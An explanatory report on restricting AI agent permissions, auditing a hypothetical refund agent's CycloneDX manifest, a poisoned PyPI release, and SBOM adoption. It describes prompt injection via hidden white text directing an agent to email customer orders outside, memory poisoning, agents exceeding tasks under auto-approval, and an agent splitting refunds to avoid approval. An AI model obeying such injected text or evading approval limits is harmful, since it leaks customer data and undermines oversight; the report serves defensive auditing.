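Many agents start with far more access than they need. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agents receive every tool from their connected servers at the start of a session. This way nobody has to work out what each task requires, but an agent asked to read one receipt may also be able to make payments.

Several newer systems try to work this out automatically:

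- AgenTRIM filters the tools at each step, so an agent that is only reading receipts wouldn't see the payment tool.
- MiniScope uses the permissions that online services already define and calculates the smallest set that covers a task.
- PRISM switches tools off in a test environment and measures how much the chance of completing the task falls.
- *SkillScope* (2026) replays a skill without a suspicious action. If the task doesn't need the action, or the user's request doesn't authorise it, SkillScope rewrites the skill to restrict it.

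Experiments like those in PRISM and SkillScope are better evidence of what an agent needs than a developer's guess, but they are short, so they can miss a tool the agent rarely uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that an estimate of the authority a task needs can be too narrow as well as too broad.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a gateway with simpler rules. A language model sorts tools into everyday categories, such as spending money or deleting something, and the user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of other tools. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

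None of these approaches is clearly best yet. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully combined low effort for users, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. For an agent with a narrow, predictable job, such as filing expenses, a short handwritten list of permitted tools is probably good enough.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

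As the pharmacy receipts example showed, a permission check can't determine what an agent uses its access for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, makes the related point that an agent can respect every permission and still do more than the user asked. Rules about recipients and amounts limit the harm, but somebody still has to judge whether an action serves the task.

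Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each acceptable. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A misleading note from a supplier causes the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a check on that call alone would not detect a problem.

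To solve this, the program records where each file's contents came from. Before the agent sends report.csv, the program traces it back to the invoice rows and checks this history against the user's restriction. In 120 test runs designed to cause violations, one agent carried out 52 forbidden actions without this check and 6 with it. The check added a median of 24 milliseconds, and the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. A second agent had similar results.

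The tests used small models and scripted situations, and the program had a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the program blocked calls it couldn't trace, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Records at a real company would often have such gaps. If the agent downloaded the invoices through a service that kept no usable record, the program couldn't trace the rows in report.csv to their source.

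Permissions can combine across agents, just as they can across skills. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before a company deploys the agents. Manifests could help because software can use them to compare many agents' permissions much faster than a person can. The comparison would find combinations that deserve attention, but it would not prove that any agent would misuse them.

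### Approval fatigue

Companies often leave difficult cases to a person, who may be tired of being asked. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Fatigue could explain that rate, but so could mostly reasonable requests from the agent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers more direct evidence from 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. These reports show how reviews fail but not how often, since few people report a prompt that worked.

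Yan compared setting rules in advance with two other ways of overseeing an agent. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action, another saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, and a third set a rule for each of four categories beforehand.

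| Group | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that the group blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI reviewer | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They also saved little or no time once Yan counted the time spent setting rules.

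This is evidence against assuming that fewer prompts make people more careful. It is weaker evidence about fatigue itself, because the study took about 11 minutes and a coding agent's user may face prompts all day. Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Yan also added people to the third group after the random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

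A better remedy is to remove the prompts that don't need human judgement. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the company has set up the sandbox correctly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes approval systems that let agents complete all 97 ordinary tasks in a test, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. Simulated users answered the prompts, so the test shows that agents can work with few interruptions but not whether people would answer well.

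The remaining prompts should explain the consequences. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% with a short statement of the combined effect. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but the benefit of giving reviewers the history is much clearer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the statement and 16 with the conventional prompt, so such prompts would be practical for large payments but not for every file the agent opens.

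Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve a single action or grant permission for a whole session. The log should record which kind of approval the user gave, because someone who approved a whole session may have seen only the first of fifty actions.

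## A worked audit of one agent

Each of these checks covers one part of an agent, but an auditor has to judge the whole agent. The agent audited here is an invented one that handles refund requests for an online retailer. If a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, decides whether the claim fits the refund policy, refunds the money if it does, and emails the customer. It runs on a hosted model and has three tools, which read orders, issue refunds and send email. It also keeps notes on customers between conversations, such as "third broken item this year". A person has to approve any refund above €100. The retailer built the agent on Microsoft Agent Framework, a real open-source toolkit for Python and .NET.

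### The refund agent's manifest

The retailer describes the agent in a CycloneDX 1.7 file:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:5b1f0c2e-8d47-4a39-9c61-2f7e3ab40d18",
  "version": 4,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-16T09:00:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "operations" }],
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "name": "refund-agent",
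      "version": "2.3",
      "manufacturer": {
        "name": "Web shop team",
        "contact": [{ "email": "webshop@retailer.example" }]
      },
      "properties": [{ "name": "shop:account", "value": "svc-refunds" }]
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "hosted-model",
      "version": "2026-09-15"
    },
    {
      "type": "framework",
      "name": "agent-framework",
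      "version": "1.26.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/agent-framework@1.26.0"
    }
  ],
  "services": [
    {
      "name": "read_orders",
      "authenticated": true,
      "data": [{ "flow": "outbound", "classification": "personal" }]
    },
    {
      "name": "issue_refund",
      "authenticated": true,
      "x-trust-boundary": true,
      "data": [{ "flow": "inbound", "classification": "financial" }],
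      "properties": [{ "name": "shop:approval-above-eur", "value": "100" }]
    },
    {
      "name": "send_email",
      "authenticated": true,
      "x-trust-boundary": true,
      "data": [{ "flow": "inbound", "classification": "correspondence" }]
    },
    {
      "name": "customer-notes",
      "authenticated": true,
      "data": [{ "flow": "bi-directional", "classification": "personal" }],
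      "properties": [{ "name": "shop:retention-days", "value": "365" }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The names that begin with "shop:" are the retailer's own. Everything else uses standard fields:

| What the entry records | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|
| Model and framework, with versions | Standard |
| Date and version of the file, and the stage it describes | Standard |
| Team that built the agent | Standard |
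| Whether each service needs a login, and which way data flows | Standard |
| Account the agent logs in with | Extension |
| Refund amount above which a person must approve | Extension |
| How long the agent keeps notes | Extension |

The extensions hold the facts that matter most to the retailer's money and its customers' privacy, but a validator wouldn't check their values.

An auditor should check the "phase" line early. CycloneDX defines seven phases, and "operations" means the file describes a running system. A file marked "design" would list only what somebody planned to use, so a difference between it and the live agent might not be an error.

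### Ten questions for the auditor

Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM around six questions for security reviewers, governance teams and incident investigators. The questions cover what the agent can do without a person, which outside systems it can affect, what sensitive data it can see or remember, whether reviewers could catch a risky change before release, whether someone could reconstruct an incident, and which controls the company should require. They accompany a threat model, a set of assumptions about how attackers and failures could do damage.

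Auditors of ordinary software have a narrower concern. According to Anchore's *SBOM as Legal Evidence*, they want proof that an SBOM matches the release the supplier shipped and that nobody has changed it since. The request is reasonable, though Anchore sells SBOM software and has an interest in making it. A signature can reveal later changes to the file. Proving that the file matches the product is harder for an agent, because its permissions and notes aren't part of any release.

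The table adapts these concerns to the refund agent and adds questions about total spending and responsibility.

| Question | Does the manifest answer it? | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and software does the agent use? | Yes | A scan of the live machine, and the model provider's usage records |
| Which customer data can it read? | Partly. "Personal" doesn't specify which details or whose orders | The records the order system returns to the agent's account |
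| How much can it pay out without approval? | Partly. €100 per refund, with no total | The payment provider's records, added up by day |
| How long does it keep notes? | Yes, 365 days | The oldest notes in the store and its backups |
| Whose words can end up in the notes? | No | A test message that asks the agent to remember something false |
| What stops a refund above €100? | Partly. It gives the limit but no approver or mechanism | A test refund of €101, and past large refunds matched with approvals |
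| What does the agent's account allow? | No. It gives only the account's name | The list of rights in each system |
| Could someone reconstruct a refund? | No | Logs for a sample of real refunds |
| What has changed since the last review? | Partly, if the retailer kept the old file | Change histories from the account and payment systems |
| Who is responsible for the agent? | Partly. It names the team that built it | A record of who approved the €100 limit |

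The manifest fully answers two of the ten questions, and both answers are only declarations. It still saves the auditor time, because without it the auditor might not know that the notes store exists or which account to look up.

To test the approval rule, the auditor should pose as a customer and ask for a €101 refund, then call "issue_refund" directly for the same amount with the agent's login, on a test copy of the payment system. The direct call is needed because a refusal in the chat may only show that the model followed its prompt that day. If the call goes through without an approver, the €100 limit is only an instruction to the model, and a customer might get past it with a cleverly worded message.

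Dutta and Moharir list four things a reviewer needs to know about each credential: what it allows, where the company stores it, how often the company replaces it, and whether it gives more access than the job requires. They also accept that a format requiring the raw credentials would fail in practice. The account name "svc-refunds" is a sensible compromise, since it's useless to a thief on its own but lets an auditor look up the account's rights in the payment system. The auditor might find there that the account can also change the bank details on file, which a reader couldn't tell from the manifest.

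To test the logs, the auditor should pick refunds from the payment provider's records and work backwards, because starting from the agent's own log would miss any refund missing from it. Fully reconstructing an €80 refund would need the five kinds of log that AgentRiskBOM covers: prompts, tool calls, retrieved documents, approvals and writes to memory. The last kind is easy to forget, but if the agent paid because of a note in its memory reading "always refund this customer", the auditor would need a record of who prompted that note to explain the refund.

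An auditor can first check the file's version number for signs of changes. CycloneDX recommends raising it by one with every modification, so if the last reviewer read version 2 and the file is now at version 4, somebody has edited it twice since. A change to the account's rights in the payment system wouldn't affect this number.

Existing assurance methods give auditors only limited help. Dutta and Moharir describe AI Risk Scanning, a framework that ties statements about a model to evidence, including checks of its integrity and its behaviour at run time. The framework currently covers only language models and treats tool calls as a possible extension. An auditor could use it to support the model entry in the refund agent's manifest, but would have to devise the refund, email and memory tests.

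### Fifty refunds of €100

Suppose a fraudster opens 50 accounts, orders a €100 item from each and reports every parcel as missing. The agent believes the reports and issues 50 refunds. Nobody has to approve any of them, because €100 is not above €100:

50 × €100 = €5,000

Every statement in the manifest is true. The payment system enforced the limit correctly, and the logs are complete. But the limit applies to each call, and nothing limits the number of calls. With 500 accounts, the loss would be €50,000.

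Honest use can cause a smaller version of the same problem. If the payment system is slow to respond, the agent might repeat a refund that has already gone through. It might also split a €250 refund into three parts so that the customer doesn't have to wait for approval. To look for all of this, an auditor can search the payment records for repeated refunds on one order and for an unusual number of refunds at or just below €100.

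The obvious remedy is a second limit, on the total. If S is the amount the agent has already refunded that day without approval, a new refund r goes through automatically only when:

r ≤ €100 and S + r ≤ L

A lower L reduces the possible loss from fraud but requires more approvals. Suppose the agent pays 40 small refunds on an ordinary day, averaging €35 each, or €1,400 in all. If L were €500, a person would have to approve about 26 routine refunds a day and might soon stop reading them. If L were €2,000, an ordinary day would need no approvals, but a fraudster who struck early in the morning could still take €2,000 in 20 refunds. The retailer may accept that loss, which is down from €5,000.

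A limit per customer would catch the split refund but not the 50 accounts. A limit that resets at midnight would allow €2,000 at 23:50 and another €2,000 at 00:10, so a rolling 24-hour limit is safer. The payment system also has to count each refund before it checks the next one. Otherwise, if S were €1,900 and two €100 requests arrived together, both could pass a check against the old total.

A richer format wouldn't necessarily have exposed this gap. Dutta and Moharir say a reviewer needs to know a tool's side effects, outside addresses, approval rules and logging to notice an unsafe outside action, but they don't list a running total. An auditor can still find the problem by asking how much the agent could pay out by midnight if nobody intervened, because this manifest sets no upper limit.

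### Customer data leaving by email

The second failure involves two tools that are harmless separately. A customer's message contains a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to send the last 200 orders to an outside address "for verification". If the agent obeys, it calls "read_orders" and then "send_email", both of which it is allowed to use, and sends customers' names, addresses and purchases outside the company.

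The manifest correctly records that personal data flows out of the order system through "read_orders" and that correspondence flows across a trust boundary into a mail system through "send_email". The agent connects these two flows because it can repeat in an email anything it has read in an order, but CycloneDX has no standard field for that connection.

Software could still infer it from the standard fields. A program would list the services that give out personal data (the orders and the notes), then the services that cross a trust boundary (refunds and email), and pair them up:

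| Data from | Could leave through | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Email | Serious, if the agent can choose the recipient |
| Customer notes | Email | Serious for the same reason |
| Orders | Refunds | Minor, since the payment provider already has most of these details |
| Customer notes | Refunds | Worth checking, if a refund has a free-text reference |

This is a good use of a manifest, because a company with forty agents could run the same search on all of them in seconds. Someone would have to sort the results, though, because nearly every customer-service agent has to write to customers about their orders and would trigger the first warning. AgentRiskBOM would help a little more, because it has fields for outside communication and for controls on what the agent sends.

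The retailer can close most of the gap by redesigning the tools. If "send_email" accepted an order number instead of an address and looked up the customer's address itself, the model could no longer choose the recipient. "read_orders" would also have to return only the orders of the customer who wrote in. Otherwise, a fraudster with an ordinary account could ask for other people's order details and have them emailed to the address registered on that account.

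To check the result, the auditor could plant a fake order under an unusual name, try to get the agent to send it elsewhere, and search the mail server's outgoing messages for that name. The auditor should try again a few days later from a different account, because the agent may have saved the instruction in its notes and could act on it in another conversation. If the name never turns up, those attempts failed, but a better-worded one might still succeed.

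### The poisoned Agent Framework releases

An inventory is well suited to a problem that users of the refund agent's real framework had in November 2026. On the 17th, someone uploaded two versions of the framework's Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI without authorisation. Microsoft confirmed this in a notice eight days later, adding that both versions contained code to steal credentials and had been removed.

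Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, relays a timeline from the security company StepSecurity. The first malicious version appeared at 20:35 UTC, and PyPI blocked it at 21:06. The attacker uploaded a second about two minutes later, which PyPI blocked at 21:16. Other accounts differ by a few minutes. Endor Labs reports in *agent-framework compromised* that it detected each version within three minutes and that the package gets about 190,000 downloads a month. At that average rate, users would have downloaded the package around 175 times during the roughly 40 minutes that a malicious version was available, though some would have requested an older version. Nobody has published the number of installations.

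*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), written for the security company Wiz, explains how the theft worked. The package added a small file of a type that Python processes at startup, so the malicious code ran whenever anyone started Python in that environment, even if no program there used the framework. It collected passwords, keys and access tokens, mainly for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and sent them to a public web address.

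This made asking people an unreliable way to find affected machines. A developer could truthfully answer "we don't use that framework" about a machine where another package had installed it. A search of manifests doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Suppose the retailer rebuilds its agent every night at 21:00 UTC with the newest version of each package, and software then updates the manifest. The build on the 17th would have installed 1.26.1. The next morning, the security team could search all the company's manifests for two identifiers:

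```text
pkg:pypi/agent-framework@1.26.1
pkg:pypi/agent-framework@1.26.2
```

The refund agent would appear in the results immediately. The team could also leave other systems alone with some confidence. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found the attack had not affected the framework's other Python packages, its .NET version or Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft toolkit.

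Searching by version also finds 1.26.2, in which the attacker renamed the malicious files. Read warns that anyone looking only for the file names from 1.26.1 would miss it.

The search works only if the inventory is detailed enough. The compromised item was a meta-package, which exists mainly to install other packages. Version 1.26.1 still installed the genuine 1.26.0 of the framework's core, so applications kept working, and an inventory that listed only "agent-framework-core" would not have revealed the compromise. CycloneDX also lets an author give a version range for a component that the product expects to be already installed, but "1.26.0 or later" covers the safe release and both malicious ones, so it would not show which was installed.

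The date of the manifest matters just as much. The one printed above lists 1.26.0, but it dates from 16 November, the day before the attack, so it can't rule out that the agent later installed the malicious package. A manifest from the 18th could also mislead. By then PyPI was again offering 1.26.0 as the newest version, so that night's build would have replaced the malicious package and produced a clean manifest, although the thief might already have had the retailer's credentials. CycloneDX recommends that software use the most recent manifest when several share a serial number. That is sensible in daily use, but after an attack the team also has to search the older manifests, which it can do only if the retailer kept them.

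Servers that build software are another likely gap. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports Endor Labs' view that the attacker mainly targeted automated build systems, which often hold powerful credentials. The refund agent's manifest describes the running agent but not the server that built it. The retailer would need a separate inventory for that server, or at least a record of what each build downloaded. KBY Technologies advises treating any installation from that period as exposed if it didn't specify an exact version.

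Once the team has its list, it should confirm each result by looking for the malicious files on the machine, and check network records for contact with the attacker's address. Uninstalling the package is a bad idea because, according to security researchers cited by KBY Technologies, Python's standard uninstall command starts Python and so runs the malicious code again. Microsoft advises rebuilding the affected environments and replacing any credentials the attacker may have obtained, Le Monde Informatique reports.

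The theft was probably limited. Read found that the attacker had used the free tier of the receiving website, which had captured at most 50 messages. However, a single message could contain working keys to a company's cloud systems.

The retailer can start by replacing "svc-refunds", the login listed on the "shop:account" line. But the malicious code also looked for passwords and keys in the environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) of up to 300 other processes on the same machine. The team would have to replace every credential stored there, and a manifest for the refund agent would not list most of them.

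## How widely manifests are published and used

The retailer could say that it uses manifests if its software can write CycloneDX files, or if it has produced one for the refund agent. It could also say so if that file contains the facts an auditor needs, such as the approval limit, or if its security team searched its files after the Agent Framework attack. These are four different situations, and we can infer little about one from figures for another. Hundreds of tools can handle bills of materials, but fewer than 1% of popular open-source projects publish one, and nobody seems to have measured how many organisations act on them.

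### Tools that support a format

CycloneDX counts more than 300 compatible tools, but that figure doesn't show how many people use them. The market for AI bills of materials is much smaller. In *Driving AI Transparency*, the Institute for Security and Technology mentions several companies that sell them and at least two open-source projects that produce them. There is no meaningful count yet of tools that support an agent's permissions and approval rules, because CycloneDX hasn't released the version with those fields.

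The evidence is better for the protocols that agents use at run time, because researchers checked individual products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP, and six, all business platforms, supported A2A.

### Public projects with an SBOM

The best recent figure for how many projects publish software bills of materials (SBOMs) comes from open-source software. In *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025) searched the code and latest releases of 26,823 repositories in April 2025. They counted only SBOMs that developers had made for security or licensing, and excluded test files, research projects and files that came with other people's packages. They found 620 SBOMs in 152 repositories, just under 0.6% of the repositories searched.

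Even this may be slightly too high for popular projects. The researchers chose most of the repositories by number of GitHub stars (similar to likes), but added 198 they found by searching for SBOM files. At least one of the 152 had only six stars, below the main sample's minimum of 35.

On the other hand, many projects may see no reason to store an SBOM, since GitHub can generate one on request for any repository whose owner has enabled its dependency list. Commercial suppliers often give SBOMs only to customers, so those SBOMs wouldn't appear in the search either. The 0.6% figure is good evidence that few open-source projects publish their own SBOM, but it provides almost no evidence about companies.

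The files also show that developers are slow to adopt new versions of a format. None of the 620 used SPDX 3.0, the first version with an AI profile, although SPDX had released it a year earlier. Only 148 used CycloneDX 1.5 or 1.6, so the other 472 had no standard place for a model card.

A survey could cover companies that a search of repositories misses, but there appears to be no recent independent one. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, which is too old to describe current practice and is not independent, because the Linux Foundation hosts SPDX.

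Surveys by companies that sell SBOM software are weak evidence too. The seller benefits from a high figure, and people who have never heard of SBOMs are less likely to answer. A company that says it uses SBOMs could have run one trial or could produce a file for every product, and the company running the survey rarely checks. Surveys about agents have similar problems. In one by the consulting firm McKinsey, 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The figure also doesn't show how many companies have an agent in use that would need a manifest.

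### Missing information about AI models

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* is the largest study of completeness for AI models. It covers the 97,940 public models on Hugging Face, out of 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads. The study ran OWASP's generator on each model and counted which fields it could fill in. Because the study generated every bill of materials itself, it measures how well publishers document their models. Nobody appears to have counted how many publishers issue their own bills of materials.

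The average score of 54 out of 100 overstates the quality of the documentation, because the generator gives 20 points for four fields that it fills in itself to identify the file and its format. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. In the model card category, the average was only 19.5%.

| Field | Share of files that contain it |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
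| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Level of autonomy | 0% |

Counting filled fields can mislead. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. A buyer whose software checked only whether the field was empty would have accepted nearly all the files.

The zeros are probably there because the generator failed to recognise information that publishers had provided. It's hard to believe that the publishers of 97,940 models never mentioned an intended use. The researchers acknowledge that the generator's method may affect which fields appear, so the zeros shouldn't count against the publishers.

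Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same generator produced every file. The files listed technical limitations for 49% of models that linked to a research paper and named their datasets, but for only 7% of models that did neither. The generator is unlikely to account for that gap, so publishers' habits probably matter a lot. The average for all of Hugging Face is probably even lower than 54, since the study left out rarely downloaded models.

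A high score doesn't necessarily mean the developer was careful. Many of the 269 models with the top score were compressed copies of well-known models, such as Llama and Gemma, that people other than the original developers had repackaged. A buyer would still need to check whether the documentation came from the original developer and applied to the compressed copy.

Ordinary SBOMs do better on completeness, though their score can't be compared directly with the Hugging Face score because the tests cover different fields. Novikov and colleagues' 620 files averaged 7.07 out of 10 on an automated quality test, which checks their structure and whether they contain the information NTIA recommends. The test doesn't measure accuracy. Of the dependencies listed in the files, 22% had no licence information.

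### What agent developers disclose

The AI Agent Index is the best source on agents that people use. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were general-purpose, publicly available and able to act with little supervision. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations to fill in 45 fields for each agent, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the results. Only four developers made substantive comments.

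The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, so about 83% had at least something in them. That sounds high, but the fields include the agent's name, website and price. Of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation, 135 (56%) were empty. The gaps varied by type of agent:

| Type | Number of agents | Empty safety fields |
|---|---|---|
| Chat agents | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
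| Business platforms | 13 | 66% |

Business platforms have the most gaps, although their customers are the most likely to need an audit. The gaps exist partly because these platforms let each customer build its own agent, so the supplier can't describe the tools and approval rules a customer will choose. The supplier could still publish how it tested the platform.

Developers also left out much of the information an auditor would use to judge an agent's controls. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing for only nine of the 30 agents, and a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself and not just its model.

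The researchers used "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. "None found" therefore doesn't prove that a control is missing, because a company may test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private. The researchers also didn't run experiments on the agents, so a filled field doesn't prove that a control works.

### The search for a deployed agent's manifest

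No company seems to have published a manifest that covers the tools, memory, permissions and approvals of an agent it has deployed. Developers do publish run-time declarations, including more than 24,000 entries in the MCP registry, but each entry describes a server, not the agent that uses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's researchers know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI bills of materials internally, but they don't name the contractors or describe the files.

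The nearest public equivalent is probably the index's entry for Claude Code, the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety fields. They published the whole index in JSON as well as in a spreadsheet format, so software can read it. The entry includes:

| Subject | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Model | Any Claude model, with a default that depends on the subscription |
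| Tools | The file system, the command line and MCP |
| Memory | Text files arranged in a hierarchy |
| Approvals | Required for running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder |
| Sandbox | Optional limits on the files and network addresses that commands can reach |
| Stopping | The user can pause or stop the agent at any time |

A buyer could use this to compare products, for example by seeing that Claude Code asks before editing files and checking which other agents do the same. But outsiders compiled the entry, and it describes the product in general, not one company's installation. "MCP" could mean a weather service or a server that makes payments. Whether Claude Code asks for approval also depends on its settings. According to another field, it can take several steps without asking when the user turns on automatic approval. The memory entry doesn't cover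 how long the files last or whose text can end up in them.

An auditor could use the entry to decide what to ask about, but would need the company's own permission files to learn what its copy of Claude Code is allowed to do. The entry is also almost a year old.

The closest thing to a demand for an agent's manifest is a model contract clause proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology. It would require a supplier to keep an inventory of an AI system's software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services, but not to hand it over. For the refund agent, the inventory would include "issue_refund" and the payment provider. It wouldn't clearly include the €100 limit or the rights of the "svc-refunds" account, since neither is a component.

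### Organisations that act on the files

The best evidence on use comes from interviews in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025), which studied nine companies in the United States and Europe that had made a particular effort to secure their software supply chains. Williams interviewed 61 people at these companies, including managers, developers and security staff, for an average of 75 minutes each. The researchers then scored each company's adoption of 73 security tasks from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted).

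The researchers found that few teams at the nine companies produced SBOMs and that none yet used other suppliers' SBOMs. Nine companies are too few to estimate an industry-wide percentage. But the researchers chose these companies because they were ahead of others, so typical companies probably do even less. They also interviewed several people at each company, which makes the result more reliable than a questionnaire that one person fills in.

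*Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that most of them found that SBOMs were not widely used for security. There seems to be no figure for how many organisations act on AI bills of materials or agent manifests.

A useful study would ask companies about specific actions, because the answers would be much harder to exaggerate than a general claim to "use" SBOMs. After the attack on Agent Framework, for example, researchers could have asked companies whether they searched their manifests for the two malicious versions, how long the search took, and whether it found any machines they would otherwise have missed.

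### Why suppliers hold back

The Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 report, by Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson, covers adoption by both suppliers and buyers. Each has a reason to wait for the other, because suppliers don't know what an AI bill of materials should contain and buyers can't easily ask for something nobody has defined.

Cost is part of the problem. If every customer wants different fields, a supplier has to prepare the same information several times, and customers need special software and training to read it. Friedman and Leiserson expect a common minimum set of fields to lower costs because toolmakers could then automate the work. They suggest 21 fields as a starting point for discussion, 12 about datasets and 9 about models.

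Trade secrets are harder to deal with because many of the largest AI developers treat their training data as confidential, so information about it is often missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the training-data fields and have suppliers mark missing facts as known unknowns. Buyers still wouldn't see the data, but they could compare how much each supplier withholds.

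Suppliers may also fear liability. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. Participants said sharing vulnerability information can expose a company to legal action, citing the US financial regulator's case against the software company SolarWinds. Friedman and Leiserson see the legal risk as an advantage for buyers, because a supplier could be in breach of contract if its product differs from its bill of materials. That risk also gives a cautious supplier a reason to disclose as little as possible.

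Buyers who ask for an SBOM don't always get a complete one. According to Hamer and colleagues, some suppliers told government agencies that they couldn't produce one, while others sent partial ones or said they used open-source software without naming it. One participant found that their agency's size helped in negotiations, but smaller agencies don't have that advantage, and some products have no good alternative. An ordinary company buying an AI agent from a large supplier probably has even less influence than a government agency.

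Friedman and Leiserson want to work on both sides at once. A group of suppliers, buyers and researchers would agree on the minimum contents of a bill of materials. Meanwhile, contracts would at first require suppliers only to know what is in their products and answer questions about it, and would later require them to hand over the bill of materials. Their model legislation allows 540 days to settle the contents and another 180 to put them into purchasing rules, almost two years in all.

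This plan seems sensible for models and datasets. Buyers who demanded files immediately would probably get many incompatible ones, and suppliers could ignore whatever a committee produced without that demand. But the plan would do less for agents. Friedman and Leiserson leave security controls out of their starting list because the field has no agreed way to describe them, and they acknowledge that a bill of materials can't fully capture how an agent behaves at a particular moment.

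The barriers are also different for an agent's permissions. The retailer can write down the €100 limit without confidential information from its model supplier, and it can read its own account's rights. But it has no standard format to use, and nobody is asking it for the file.

### The charge that nobody reads them

Critics call SBOMs paperwork that suppliers produce to satisfy a rule and customers then ignore. Some support for this comes from people who want SBOMs to succeed. Hamer and colleagues report that participants in earlier industry meetings had described SBOM production as "mere checkmarks", with companies doing the minimum. Radanliev and colleagues, who propose a more advanced kind of SBOM, write that end users don't use SBOMs in a meaningful way and don't know what to do with them.

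Radanliev and colleagues also say that software developers use SBOMs extensively, but concede that most developers may not be using them for security at all. They give no figures for either claim. They argue more convincingly that nobody can know, because organisations don't report how they use SBOMs.

Part of the difficulty is that an SBOM may list a faulty library without showing whether the product uses the faulty part, which a customer needs to know before deciding what to do. Suppliers can provide this information in a separate machine-readable statement called VEX, but the government participants said that few write one unless a customer tells them to. A customer may therefore receive a long list of possible problems with no guidance on which ones matter.

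Defenders reply that the files save work when people do use them. One participant in Hamer and colleagues' meeting said that an SBOM made it possible to check only the components that had changed in a new version, without analysing the whole program again. Another expected suppliers to update old components to avoid embarrassment once customers could see them. A company could measure the first benefit, but the second is a prediction that depends on customers looking at the files, or on suppliers believing they might.

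In September, Friedman said in RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026) that awareness of SBOMs was widespread and the tools were fairly healthy. He said that companies that once sold software just for SBOMs had all changed direction because they realised that the point was to use the file, not just to have it. He considers SBOMs basic hygiene and finds it unreasonable to complain that they don't solve every problem. Friedman has promoted SBOMs for about a decade and advises Spice Labs, which sponsored the discussion, so his optimism needs independent support. The interviews at the nine companies, published a year earlier, suggest that use was lagging well behind the tools.

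His report with Leiserson is more specific about where the tools fall short. Software names are inconsistent, a hash is hard to calculate for a very large dataset or a shared document folder that keeps changing, and there is no standard vocabulary for facts such as how training data was cleaned and filtered. The government participants also complained that different tools still produce different SBOMs for the same software, which is consistent with Prado and colleagues' tests.

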